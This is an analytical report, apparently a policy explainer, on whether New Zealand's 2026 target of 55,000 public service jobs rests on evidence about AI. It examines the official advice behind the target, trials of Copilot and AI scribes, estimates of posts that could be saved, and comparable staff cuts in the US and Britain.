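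The quotations also contain errors. In the release as circulated, the PSA warned of a "government formerly democratic but substantively shaped by algorithmic systems", but Henderson and Scrimgeour wrote "formally democratic". A formally democratic government still has elections and a parliament, even if algorithms shape its decisions, while a formerly democratic one is no longer a democracy. The union also introduced the passage with the words "as the report states", which presents it as a finding. Henderson and Scrimgeour ask whether such an outcome could happen, as a scenario to examine. They consider it plausible, so the union was right that they were worried.

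The union left two words out of a second quotation without marking the omission. Henderson and Scrimgeour say the purpose of AI in government should include "stronger oversight and enforcement", but the union quoted only "stronger oversight". Enforcement covers uses such as detecting fraud in benefit claims and tax returns, which are harder to present as help for public servants and the people they serve.

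Fitzsimons also said the report "cites Australia's Robodebt as a cautionary tale", referring to a discredited scheme that used automation to pursue people for welfare debts. Henderson and Scrimgeour mention Robodebt only in the bibliography and in an endnote, as an example of past IT failures. They do not develop the comparison with New Zealand, though Robodebt may well be a useful warning.

### The charge of partisanship

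Audrey Young, a political columnist at the New Zealand Herald, accused the union of judging cuts by the party that made them. David Farrar reproduced much of her column on his political blog, Kiwiblog, on 8 June, in *The union that doesn't stand up for its members* (Farrar, 2026). In the excerpts, Young compared two statements by Duane Leo. In August 2023, when a Labour government announced NZ$4 billion in savings, Leo said that "savings need to be found". In May 2026 he called the present government's NZ$2.4 billion plan "an act of wilful destruction". Young said the union did great work for its members and that this government was more hostile to unions than Labour would be. But she thought the union should "drop the pretence" of neutrality and affiliate to the Labour Party.

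The contrast in tone is real, but Young was wrong to call Labour's cuts "even deeper", at least for departments. Labour cut baselines by 1% or 2%, while the 2026 cuts reach 12%. Only NZ$1.4 billion of Labour's savings came from departments' baselines, according to RNZ's *Government shaves off $4b* (2023). Most of the rest came from unspent programme money, capital projects and smaller allowances for new spending in later Budgets. Labour expected to make part of the baseline cuts by spending less on contractors and consultants. Chris Hipkins, then prime minister, said he did not expect significant public service job losses, according to the NZ Herald, whereas the 2026 plan included a staff reduction target.

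Leo's 2023 statement was also more conditional than the short quotation suggests. He hoped the savings would not mean cuts to existing jobs and welcomed an instruction to chief executives to consult workers, according to Scoop's *Public Service Workers Must Help Identify Savings In Government New Cost Cutting*. A union has reason to react more strongly to a plan that removes thousands of its members' jobs.

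Young still had a point about party politics. In the same statement, Leo attacked National and ACT for promising "reckless" tax cuts and called Labour's approach "more responsible". Less than three weeks later, the PSA (2023) called National's plan to save NZ$600 million by Christmas "heartless" and "reckless". Farrar contrasted the PSA with the Taxpayers' Union, which he said had often criticised the National-led government despite being centre-right itself.

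The PSA does not seem to have publicly replied to Young. On 25 June it opened an election campaign to remove the coalition, and Leo called the union's position an "unequivocal stance".

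## Did the advice behind the job target rest on what AI can do?

Ministers set the 55,000 target as a share of the population, not from an estimate of the work AI could take over. In the advice they received, AI was a way to reach the target and, for Sir Brian Roche, a reason to go lower. But the released papers contain little modelling of what AI would save or cost.

The Treasury published its advice on the Budget, including the public service plan, on 10 September 2026. RNZ, which had been asking for the plan's background papers since June, went through 16 documents, most of them advice from the Public Service Commission to its minister. Its account appeared on 1 October in IT Brief's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026).

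### The first plans

Work on budget cuts began before work on the job target. The Treasury's *Key Documents Portfolio* (2026), an index of the Budget papers, lists advice on baseline savings from 9 May 2025, a year before the announcement. By October 2025 the Treasury was advising on how to combine baseline cuts with "public sector transformation". None of the titles in the index mentions AI, although a title is weak evidence of what a paper contains.

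By August 2025, Roche had a plan to merge the 42 agencies into 15 to 20 within five years, with shared technology and "a lot more AI". He was about to discuss it with Christopher Luxon, Nicola Willis and the associate minister Chris Bishop, and wrote, "This is what you have asked me to do." AI was part of the reform nine months before ministers announced any job cuts, but at that stage Roche's figures were for agencies, not staff.

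Officials, however, forecast that staff numbers would grow by 4% in 2026, or roughly 2,500 people, partly because departments were hiring to meet the government's own priorities. Corrections and "customer-facing" departments such as Inland Revenue were adding to the pressure for more staff.

In November 2025 officials discussed reducing the public service to 57,400 staff, the earliest staff figure in RNZ's account. That number probably comes from *Driving Efficiency and Fiscal Sustainability*, a joint report of 18 November by the Treasury, the prime minister's department and the Public Service Commission, listed in the Treasury's *Public Service Transformation* release. Officials warned that the workforce had not shrunk by so much since the early 1990s reforms, and that such a cut "would entail risks to front-line services".

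They also doubted a cap on staff numbers, advising that it would send a clear signal but could, on its own, lower the quality of services and lead to failures of regulation. They thought tight budgets were a better way to shrink departments. The Commission had given Willis similar advice when she was the public service minister, telling her that it did not recommend "blunt instruments" such as caps and hiring freezes for moving resources, according to *Nicola Willis Urged To Heed Sensible Advice Of The Public Service Commission*, a PSA release on Scoop from the first round of cuts.

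### How 60,000 became 55,000

Ministers remained interested in limiting staff numbers. On 10 February 2026 the Treasury emailed advice on a staff cap for a meeting with Judith Collins, then the public service minister. In April, the Public Service Commission told her successor, Paul Goldsmith, in its *Briefings to the Incoming Minister for Public Service and Digitising Government* (2026) that ministers were considering a staff target "to complement their fiscal sustainability objectives". The Commission described the target as a budget measure and discussed AI in a different part of the briefing, as an example of slow and uncoordinated use of new technology.

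Officials were working towards 60,000 staff by 2029 when Goldsmith told them to "think about 55,000 as a starting point". RNZ reported that this happened three weeks before the Budget, or about 7 May. It was probably earlier, because Roche wrote to Goldsmith about the lower figure in April and a paper asking Cabinet to agree to it is dated 4 May. Goldsmith probably gave the instruction within about three weeks of becoming minister on 8 April.

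Officials replied that a target of 55,000 could increase the risks to departments' performance. "We would advise extending the timeframe", they wrote, and suggested adding two years, to 2031. The table compares the options with the December 2025 count of 63,657 FTE, assuming each deadline falls mid-year.

| Option | Deadline | FTE to remove | Share of staff | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
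| 57,400, discussed in November 2025 | Not reported | 6,257 | 10% | – |
| 60,000, the working goal in April 2026 | 2029 | 3,657 | 6% | 1,000 |
| 55,000, with the officials' extension | 2031 | 8,657 | 14% | 1,600 |
| 55,000, as announced | 2029 | 8,657 | 14% | 2,500 |

Between December 2023 and December 2025, the workforce shrank by about 1,000 FTE a year. Reaching the 60,000 goal would have meant continuing at that pace, while the announced target requires cuts almost two and a half times as fast. With the extra two years, departments would still have had to cut faster than before, but the increase would have been much smaller.

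Nothing in RNZ's account suggests that officials changed their view of AI between the two figures. The second figure was 1% of a population of 5.5 million, the "historic norm" ministers later cited publicly.

Within days of the officials' warning, Roche backed the 2029 deadline. He told Goldsmith that 55,000 would be challenging and require "a higher risk tolerance from both ministers and chief executives". He still wanted ministers to treat it as the least they should aim for, so that "the full impact and value of AI is captured", and said he was open to a lower number. Much of the advice came from Roche's own Commission, so he may have been overruling his staff.

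Of the advice that RNZ describes, Roche's letter links AI to the job target most directly, but Roche wrote it after Goldsmith had named the number. Roche said the target would mean a more "aggressive/targeted approach to AI", which makes greater use of AI a consequence of the target. The passages that RNZ quotes include no estimate of the staff time AI would save.

### What officials had calculated

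RNZ's journalists found scores of pages of advice on cutting to 60,000 or 55,000 jobs, but little detailed modelling of how departments would make the cuts, what they would save, or what using more AI would cost.

Officials may have done modelling that the public has not seen. They blanked out most of the 4 May paper, which dealt with managing back-office cuts and the transformation, citing the confidentiality of advice to ministers. In the visible parts, they called the plan's milestones "ambitious" and warned of "difficult choices and trade-offs". But when people asked Goldsmith for evidence in May, he did not offer a favourable estimate of AI's effects, which he would have had every reason to mention if he had one.

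Officials did have savings forecasts for a related programme, the Digital Government Target State, in which groups of agencies share computer systems instead of each buying its own. Cabinet endorsed it in December 2025, and Collins published the Cabinet decisions in February 2026 in the Public Service Commission's *Driving Down the Cost of Digital in Government*. In the April briefing, officials forecast potential savings of NZ$200–330 million by mid-2028, rising to NZ$2.3–3.7 billion by the end of the seventh year and NZ$3.7–5.9 billion by the end of the tenth.

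Those savings would arrive too slowly to cover the budget cuts. By mid-2028 the cuts will have taken about NZ$600 million from agencies, roughly two to three times the forecast digital savings. Ministers are counting on NZ$2.4 billion in savings by mid-2030. If the digital programme's third year ends in mid-2028, its lowest forecast savings would not reach a similar amount until mid-2032, three years after the deadline for the job target. Officials also told Goldsmith that shared systems might cost more or take longer at first, and that the full benefits would need "targeted investment" centrally and in agencies.

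Even these forecasts were uncertain. *Information request regarding advice and modelling underpinning estimated digital cost savings* (2026), released by the Public Service Commission, gives some of the calculations behind the digital savings in a Cabinet paper. The Commission cautioned that the figures came from different stages of the work and might not match each other or the Cabinet paper.

Officials expected the savings to come mainly from fewer government computer systems and a more efficient structure, rather than from AI doing the work of staff. Willis did expect AI to take over part of the work in areas such as payroll and human resources. Officials expected standardising back-office systems to save NZ$160 million over ten years, because agencies would no longer duplicate legal work, procurement and configuration. That averages NZ$16 million a year, less than 3% of the NZ$597 million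 a year that ministers wanted from the public service cuts.

Cabinet's targets for the digital programme did not measure AI either. By June 2028 it wanted four million digital identity credentials, two million downloads of a government app and ten groups of agencies working towards shared systems. It also wanted to cut agencies' planned digital investment, which was NZ$13 billion in 2024, by 15%.

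Officials wrote in their advice to Goldsmith that AI could bring "huge benefits" by performing "high-volume low-value tasks" and freeing resources for more valuable work. They did not put a figure on the benefits or say that departments would need fewer people. Collins had agreed a similarly cautious AI work programme in late 2025. The New Zealand Government's *Public Service AI work programme to 2027* provides for a shared collection of AI tools and an "accelerator" to spread uses that are valuable, cheap and low-risk.

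The Commission also told ministers that back-office staff outnumbered front-line staff by 4,500 in late 2025, although it has no formula for sorting staff into the two groups. It warned that many back-office roles support front-line services indirectly, so careless cuts could harm both those services and "the uptake of new technology". An IT specialist who installs an AI system, for instance, counts as back office. Cutting such posts early may delay the savings that are supposed to make up for the cuts.

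### Replies to information requests

In June and July 2026 the Commission refused four requests under the Official Information Act because the information did not exist. Two of the refusals are weak evidence about the wider plan because they concern only the Commission's own organisation. On 19 June the Public Service Commission (2026) refused a request about AI and its own staff because it had not yet decided how to carry out the reforms. On 6 July the Public Service Commission (2026) gave the same reason for refusing a request about its timetable for cuts and the effects on Māori staff and Northland.

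The Commission had fewer than 400 full-time-equivalent staff in April, including those in the government's digital agency. We can't tell from its answers what Inland Revenue or the Ministry of Social Development had planned. An agency could also reasonably be undecided a month or two after the announcement.

On 8 July, the Public Service Commission (2026) answered a request for any advice on AI related to the Budget announcement from the Government Digital Delivery Agency, the Commission's unit that leads on AI across government, or from experts the agency had hired. The Commission replied that the unit had given none. Ministers therefore told every public body to make AI a basic part of its work without advice on that announcement from the officials responsible for AI.

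That reply does not cover the Treasury or the rest of the Commission. It presumably does not cover Roche's letter to Goldsmith either. Roche was also acting as the government's chief digital officer in April, but the Commission seems to have treated the letter as advice from the commissioner, not from the digital unit.

In refusing the request on 29 June, the Public Service Commission (2026) said it held no briefings, emails or reports on AI procurement, strategy, contracts or pilots in the public service. Yet its April briefing had included a section on speeding up the use of AI, and it had promised Goldsmith a copy of the AI work programme. In the same reply, it mentioned an AI chatbot for government websites that had moved from a pilot to regular use. The Commission may have thought the request was about commercial dealings. Its refusal is poor evidence that officials had done no work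 on AI, but the letter does confirm that the public service had guidance and a work programme for AI and no "specific AI Strategy".

### Roche's case for setting the number first

Roche had a serious argument for setting a target before anyone knew how much AI could save. He told Goldsmith that chief executives would have to identify programmes to stop, and added, "We have tried this before with very limited success." The staff figures support that claim. After two years of restructuring, the workforce was only 3% below its peak, and it then began to grow again.

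A staff limit also makes managers turn at least some of the time AI saves into lower spending, which better forecasts would not do. Without a limit, a manager whose team saves ten hours a week can put that time into better service, and the department still pays the same salaries. AI is also improving so quickly that an estimate from 2026 could be badly wrong by 2029.

Roche made a similar argument publicly in June, when he told interest.co.nz in *Inside the 'once in 40 year opportunity to redesign and reinvent'* that the public service could not keep cutting costs and had to "innovate out of it", with technology "at the heart". He said departments would not reach the staff target unless they reinvented how they delivered services. Chief executives had less than two weeks left to propose what the whole public service could look like, and he wanted advice ready for the next government. Cabinet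 had therefore set the size of the workforce before anyone had designed the smaller organisation.

Roche's model was Inland Revenue, the tax department. It had spent NZ$1.5 billion over several years replacing its old systems, moved to a modern platform in 2021 and shut down 400 old applications, according to interest.co.nz's *Public Service Commissioner Brian Roche on AI, accountability*. Roche said the rest of the public service would go through the same process. The example shows that a New Zealand department can rebuild its technology, but that the work is slow and expensive. Inland Revenue completed the move before tools such as ChatGPT existed, so the example is not evidence about today's AI.

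In the same interview, Roche called the fall in headcount "unavoidable" because the government had told departments how much to save. He said AI was really important but "not the only thing", and also cited mergers, fewer layers of management and simpler processes. He did not think machines should run the public service by themselves. He said AI could only draft policy advice, and the official would remain accountable for it. He also said the chief executive, or whoever else had the right to make the decision, would be responsible for an AI system's mistakes, which partly answers a concern raised by the law lecturer Joshua Yuvaraj.

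He said the government was still working out which data it had to keep under its own control rather than leave with overseas companies. He also did not know how new staff would learn their jobs once AI did the simpler tasks. A commentator quoted in The Spinoff's *The government is betting on AI* gave the example of junior policy advisers, who learn to recognise political risks by drafting replies to Official Information Act requests. Willis had named those replies as work AI could partly do.

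Luxon acknowledged that chief executives and ministers knew less about AI than they needed to, but said there was no time to wait. Goldsmith also rejected the suggestion that the government should make rules for AI before the transformation began, so agencies had only voluntary guidelines.

Uncertainty about AI is a reason to act without waiting for a perfect forecast, but also to leave room for error. The officials' proposal of a 55,000 limit by 2031 would have done both, keeping pressure on departments while giving them two more years to install and test new systems. Roche's argument supports a firm target but not the 2029 deadline. Ministers kept some flexibility by calling the target "in-principle", although the budget cuts follow a fixed timetable.

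### What "excuse" could mean

The PSA's claim that AI was an "excuse" could mean that ministers gave a false reason to hide the real one. The released papers do not support that reading. Ministers said openly that they wanted to save money and return the public service to its former share of the population, and officials described the staff target to Goldsmith in similar terms. AI had been part of Roche's plans since August 2025. His private advice also matches what he told journalists, which suggests he believed it.

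An excuse can also be a sincere reason that people rely on more than the evidence justifies, and the papers give the union's claim more support in that sense. Officials warned about front-line services in November and about performance in April. Ministers chose a lower number than the one that prompted the November warning, and an earlier date than officials advised after the April one. Roche defended the choice largely by pointing to what AI and other technology would make possible, but the released papers contain no estimate of whether that technology could replace the work of 8,700 people by 2029.

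The move from 60,000 to 55,000 roles is the best evidence that ministers did not base the target on AI. If they had, the further cut of 5,000 should have followed from a more optimistic estimate of the technology. Instead, Goldsmith named the figure and Roche then called for more AI to reach it.

Ministers could fairly say they never claimed to have calculated the target from AI's abilities. But public servants' historical share of the population is no evidence that departments can do their present work with 14% fewer staff. Ministers were relying on mergers, simpler processes and technology to make that possible, and the chief executives had not yet worked out how much each could contribute.

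## How much work can AI save in a government office?

In most published trials, AI saved office staff between ten minutes and half an hour a day, usually by their own estimates. Nearly all of those trials tested chat assistants, mainly Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024 and early 2025. A chat assistant answers one request at a time, and the worker does everything in between. By late 2026 the leading AI models also worked as agents, which carry out a series of steps in other software until a task is finished. They often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI could therefore save more now than those trials found, but no government seems to have published a trial that measures how much office work agents save.

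### Recent evidence from New Zealand

The newest New Zealand trial, held in March 2026 at the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), is also one of the smallest. Seven people used Copilot to draft ministers' letters, which staff then checked. The project aimed to make drafting better and faster, improve the experience for everyone involved, and build staff's AI skills, according to slides by MBIE and its partners at Victoria University of Wellington. Pennington reported that the evaluators found significant efficiency benefits as long as people controlled the tool and reviewed its work.

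Copilot also made things up, strayed outside the minister's area of responsibility, used the wrong tone and left placeholders unfilled. Most staff accepted the first draft or made only minor edits, and the evaluators relied on a later review step to catch the mistakes. Part of the time saved may therefore have come from light checking, and more careful checking would have made the letters safer but saved less time.

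The evaluators recommended that new staff work without AI for six months so that they could learn the job. They also proposed a system of agents that would sort letters by complexity, find the relevant policy, choose a prompt and write a first draft for a person to review. The ministry said in December that these were not its recommendations, but that it was testing agents on ministers' correspondence. Fleur Fitzsimons of the PSA said the trial had shown that AI works only when "a human being checks every word". The evaluators also insisted on human review, but in less strict terms.

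Surveys of government bodies show how quickly AI is spreading, but not how much work it saves. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency AI survey* (2026) found 545 uses of AI in 59 organisations, up from 272 uses in 70 organisations the year before. Only 31% of the 545 uses, or about 170, were in operation. The survey counts a tool that one team uses occasionally the same way as a chatbot that answers thousands of questions. In a 2025 staff census cited by the Public Service Commission, before the job target was set, a third of public servants had tried AI at work and 14% used it regularly.

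The AI scribe that Nicola Willis mentioned in May has better evidence behind it, because its evaluators measured how many patients clinicians saw as well as how much time they saved. Ten clinicians used it for two months in the emergency department at Hawke's Bay, and each saw one more patient per shift on average, according to eHealthNews.nz. RNZ's *AI scribe cuts after-hours admin in hospital EDs, trial finds* (2025) reported that an assessment of the pilots in Hawke's Bay and Whanganui found an 81% fall in after-hours administrative work. The scribe's maker, Heidi Health, said the time needed to write up a patient's notes had dropped from 17 minutes to four, according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe tool rolled out to EDs*.

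Ten clinicians are a small sample, and the scribe's maker has an interest in the result. RNZ (2025) reported that some doctors wanted a more effective evaluation before accepting that the benefits would last under the pressures of emergency medicine. Health New Zealand still bought 1,000 licences, and Simeon Brown, the health minister, later announced that every emergency department had access. RNZ also reported that 80% of the staff surveyed at Middlemore Hospital in Auckland said the scribe improved productivity or efficiency. The hospitals used the time saved to treat more patients rather than to employ fewer doctors.

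Inland Revenue and the Ministry of Social Development, two of the largest departments, do not appear to have published comparable evaluations of AI in their offices.

### Earlier trials of chat assistants

Britain has published the most detailed evidence. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers a trial at the country's welfare ministry from October 2024 to March 2025. The ministry gave Copilot to 3,549 head office staff but not to front-line staff, such as those in job centres. Unlike the other British evaluations, this one had a large comparison group. Researchers surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, asking how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks.

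Users reported spending 10 minutes less than non-users. The gap grew to 19 minutes once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, chiefly in their interest in AI, so almost half of the final estimate depends on that adjustment. They reasoned that, without AI, enthusiasts might spend longer than other people on tasks such as refining emails. Licences went to volunteers and to people nominated by colleagues, and the researchers had no data from before the trial.

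The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret because the researchers presented it as the daily saving across the eight tasks, but it matches the average of their separate estimates for each task. Those estimates range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for finding information, and they add up to 155 minutes. A daily saving that large is implausible, because only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The study is good evidence that Copilot saved some time, but its estimate of how much is uncertain.

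The best-known figure, 26 minutes a day, comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Twelve British government organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 employees from October to December 2024, and 7,115 of them answered a survey near the end. Each chose a range for the time saved per day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the top one as 60 minutes. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported over half an hour. The experiment had no comparison group, and people who liked Copilot may have been more likely to reply.

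The Government Digital Service calculated that saving 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 working days a year, but it could not identify how people spent the time they saved. It left Copilot's agents out of the study because Microsoft introduced them partway through. New Zealand's Public Service Commission cited the trial in December 2025 as an example of what AI could do. It put the saving at "almost two working weeks" a year, although 13 working days is more than two and a half weeks, and did not mention that the saving was self-reported.

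One of the twelve organisations, Britain's Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely at individual tasks in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, 300 of about 1,000 licence holders kept a diary, recording 1,424 uses of Copilot. They noted how long each task took and guessed how long it would have taken without AI. Unlike in other trials, the evaluators then counted the time as lost if someone did not use what Copilot produced or did a task only because Copilot was available.

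| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The correction made little difference to drafting, but it removed about three-quarters of the apparent saving from brainstorming and editing, because much of that work was new or people discarded the result.

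The evaluators also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do the same tasks. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for non-users, and did it more accurately. They took longer to analyse data in Excel, and their work was worse. The results show that the benefit varied by task, but the groups were too small to show much else. The poor spreadsheet results are also probably out of date.

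The trade ministry's evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings led to higher productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. But the evaluators said productivity was not a key aim and that they had collected little data on it, so their findings do not show that productivity stayed the same.

Trials elsewhere produced similar or larger estimates. Microsoft's *How generative AI is driving results in New Zealand’s public sector* (2024) reports that staff at a New Zealand public agency said Copilot saved them 10 hours a month, or about 28 minutes per working day. This is close to the British figure, although Microsoft sells Copilot. The US state of Pennsylvania trained 175 employees to use ChatGPT and reported an average saving of 95 minutes when they used it to draft and summarise long documents, according to McCue's *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator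 Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* (2026). That average covers only the times when employees used the tool, so it will naturally be higher than an average over every working day.

### From minutes to posts

A department can cut a post without reducing its output only if AI really saves time and managers can combine the time saved across staff. Workers' own reports are a poor guide to whether the savings are real. Private companies show a similar gap between the gains workers notice and those their employers can measure. *AI boosts workers, but firms see no productivity gain* (Mitchell, 2026) compared two surveys. In one, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. In the other, 83% of nearly 9,000 senior executives said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity. The surveys asked different people, and both answers could be right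 if workers spend the time saved on things that do not raise the firm's output.

The time saved also has to come in usable amounts. If each person saves 26 minutes a day, it takes about 17 people to free one working day. In a processing centre where 17 people handle the same kind of application, a manager can choose not to replace the next person who leaves and share the work among the other 16. A policy team of five, each with a different subject, frees a little over two hours a day between them, but none of the five jobs disappears. An office can cut posts more easily when AI takes over a whole task, such as answering routine letters, than when it makes everyone slightly faster.

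Staff at the British welfare ministry put most of the time they saved back into work. Of the users who saved time, 89% said they used it for other tasks, and around 60% used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan. One said they could now get to projects that were important but not urgent. Such projects benefit the public if they are worthwhile, but a department that cuts the post loses that benefit. At the trade ministry, some staff used the time for training or a lunchtime walk.

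Checking AI output uses up some of the time it saves. A few people at the welfare ministry found that verifying Copilot's answers took so long that they would have done better without it. At the trade ministry, users spent less time than usual checking about half of the emails they wrote with Copilot, but more time checking almost a third of the presentations. An agent that finishes a longer task gives its reviewer more to check at once. Examining every step reduces the time saved, but the department has to accept more risk if officials don't do it.

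Demand can rise as well. Mahroum warns in *AI could make governments slower* that AI could create more work for public agencies than human decision-makers can realistically oversee. Members of the public can use the same tools to write longer complaints, more appeals and more requests for official information, all of which need answers. The trade ministry's diaries showed that some new demand also comes from within agencies. In a hospital emergency department, patients are already waiting, which is one reason the scribe led to more consultations.

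Licence prices are a smaller obstacle. The Australian Treasury estimated that a Copilot licence for a mid-level official would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for more valuable work, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. That is a tenth of the saving reported in Britain. But a department pays for the licence immediately and reduces its spending only if it uses the freed time to employ fewer people or buy less. Microsoft's claim of a 287% return at the New Zealand agency has the same weakness, because it values the time saved at the workers' hourly pay.

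AI licences may also go to people who gain little from them. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* found that almost two-thirds of users considered Copilot useful for basic administration, but that it had limited value for more complex work. The evaluation recommended giving licences to staff who could demonstrate likely benefits.

Installing AI properly costs more than the licence. The British government found that training was essential and that getting people to use Copilot took substantial effort. Agents need more preparation, because a department has to connect them to its case files and payment systems, decide what they may change and record what they do. Many of New Zealand's systems are old and separate, so departments would have to do much of that work before seeing the savings.

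### A worked example

The British figure of 26 minutes a day is 5.8% of a 7.5-hour working day. If all 63,700 staff saved that much time and departments could pool every minute, the saving would equal roughly 3,700 full-time posts. To meet the target of cutting 13.7% of staff and still do the same work in the same way, departments would need to save roughly 62 minutes of everyone's day.

The 3,700 is a generous estimate for a chat assistant like the one tested in 2024. It assumes that self-reports are accurate, that prison officers and park rangers save as much time as office workers, and that nobody was already using AI in December 2025. It also assumes that demand does not rise and that running the systems requires no new staff. The table relaxes some of these assumptions one at a time. The 80% is roughly the share of licence holders who used Copilot in the British trial, while the 60%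 and the half are only illustrations.

| Assumption added at each step | Posts saved |
|---|---|
| Everyone saves 26 minutes and departments pool all of it | 3,700 |
| Only 60% of staff do suitable desk work | 2,200 |
| Only 80% of those staff use the tool | 1,800 |
| Departments can turn half of the time saved into posts | 900 |

On these assumptions, AI would account for about a tenth of the 8,700 posts. Other assumptions would change that share, but a chat assistant that saves 26 minutes cannot deliver the whole cut even in the most favourable case. Ministers also expected to reduce posts by merging agencies and simplifying their work.

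Agents could save more time per person, and by taking over complete tasks they could let departments cut more posts for each hour saved. Suppose agents saved two hours a day for the same staff as in the table. If departments could still use only half of that time, they could cut about 4,100 posts. If they could use all of it, they could cut about 8,200, close to the whole target. The two hours are an assumption, but a plausible one for someone who spends most of the day on routine correspondence or data entry, and the British trials cannot rule it out.

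Agents would save the most time in jobs made up of repeated digital tasks, and little in prisons or on home visits. A department with a lot of processing work might manage a cut far deeper than 13.7%, while another could not safely lose anyone. A calculation for the whole public service cannot show which departments could make cuts. To find out, departments would need to measure their own work before and after they introduce agents.

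### The argument that the benefits are uncertain

In the week of the May announcement, Barbara Allen, Jonathan Boston and Michael Macaulay, three academics at Victoria University of Wellington, argued that it was far from certain that fewer staff and more AI would give taxpayers better value. They accepted that some "highly specific trials" had shown promising results, but they objected to concluding from these that AI could support job cuts, mergers and better services at once.

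Allen, Boston and Macaulay were most concerned about lost expertise. When experienced staff leave, a department loses knowledge of how its programmes work and why earlier attempts failed. The government was also cutting its spending on consultants, so departments would have less outside help to replace that knowledge. Meanwhile, AI would increase the need for people who could choose systems, supervise them and recognise bad results. They feared that departments would end up dependent on the companies selling the technology. They also thought the laws and rules needed for such a change were not yet in place.

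The three were sceptical of restructuring in general. They cited research by Annika Naschitzki, a graduate of their university, who counted 484 public sector restructurings between 2018 and 2021. They also questioned whether 1% of the population was a historic norm. In 1985 the public service had 88,000 full-time-equivalent staff for 3.3 million people, or 2.7%, and in 1995 it had 35,000 for 3.67 million, just under 1%. The norm therefore depends on the starting date. Willis's 33 years began after the large reforms of the 1980s, so these figures do not contradict her.

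Finally, they distinguished efficiency from cost cutting. A department becomes more efficient if it provides a better service for the same money, as the emergency departments did when doctors saw more patients. If it spends less and its service gets worse, it may not have become more efficient. The government had targets for staff numbers and savings, but none for the quality of the remaining staff's work.

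The best reply to the three academics is that keeping the public service as it is would also be a gamble. Sir Brian Roche told ministers that the fragmented system imposed "massive" costs on the economy, according to released papers described in IT Brief. If departments waited for firm evidence about each new tool, the tool would be obsolete before they bought it. Britain's welfare ministry, for example, published the results of its Copilot trial about ten months after the trial ended, when AI agents were becoming common. By mid-2029 the technology will be nearly five years newer than the version the Copilot trials tested.

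This is a good answer to anyone who wants to postpone AI, but Allen, Boston and Macaulay objected instead to doing everything at once. Faster progress in AI does not remove their concern about expertise, because a department still needs people who know its work well enough to hand it over to an agent and notice when the agent is wrong. Five months before the announcement, Roche's own Commission had given similar advice about restructuring, saying that reform should be "grounded in a clear understanding of costs and benefits" and that departments should make changes gradually so they could learn from them.

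## Has any government replaced staff with AI on this scale?

The United States, Britain and Canada have made or planned large cuts to their public services while adopting AI. None has shown that AI took over the work of the people who left. To disprove the PSA's claim, a government would need to make a cut of similar size, use AI to do the work of the departed staff, and keep its services going.

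Other governments have made cuts of that size. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted nearly 256,000 fewer employees at 22 large agencies in January 2026 than in December 2024. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies, lost more than a third of its staff over the same period, according to Columbia Gorge News. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, cut 31,000 people in 2025. Britain made a deep cut before generative AI existed, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers*.

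| Workforce | Period | Fall in staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand core public service (planned) | December 2025 to mid-2029 | 8,700 | 13.7% |
| 22 US federal agencies | December 2024 to January 2026 | 256,000 | 11% |
| GSA | December 2024 to January 2026 | – | 36.8% |
| IRS | 2025 | 31,000 | 28% |
| British civil service | 2010 to 2016 | about 90,000 | 19% |
| Canadian federal public service (planned) | 2023/24 to 2028/29 | about 40,000 | 10% |

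Of the nearly 378,000 US federal employees who left, 83% retired or resigned voluntarily, including about 129,000 under a "deferred resignation" scheme. The government therefore lost the people who accepted its offers to leave, whether or not software could do their jobs.

### The General Services Administration

GSA has a target of saving and automating one million hours of work, according to its deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, in Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). In June 2026 Lynch said that about 70% of staff regularly used AI, up from 15% in early 2025, and that automation had saved about 400,000 hours. Another 500,000 hours came from tasks that employees had suggested dropping or simplifying, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). More than half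 of the reported savings therefore came from reviewing the work, which an agency can do without AI.

A million hours is also small compared with the staff losses. A full-time employee works roughly 1,800 hours a year after leave and holidays, so a million hours a year would equal about 550 posts. The agency's buildings arm, the Public Buildings Service, lost more than 2,500. Even if GSA saved a million hours every year, all in that division, the savings would make up for only about a fifth of its losses. The 400,000 hours from automation would equal about 220 posts, or fewer if those hours were saved over more than a year.

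GSA did not present AI as a substitute for staff. Stephen Ehikian, a former acting head of the agency, said automation had saved over 300,000 hours in six months but was "not about eliminating workers", FedScoop reported. GSA says the first aim of its AI projects is "drudge reduction", which would free employees for more valuable work.

The Public Buildings Service cut staff for reasons other than AI. Officials said they were reorganising to make services more consistent and reduce duplication, according to GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2026). The division shrank from almost 5,700 people in September 2024 to just over 3,100 in November 2025, without any workforce planning. It offered every employee the chance to resign, then moved the remaining staff to fill the gaps. In December 2025 officials still did not know how many more people they needed.

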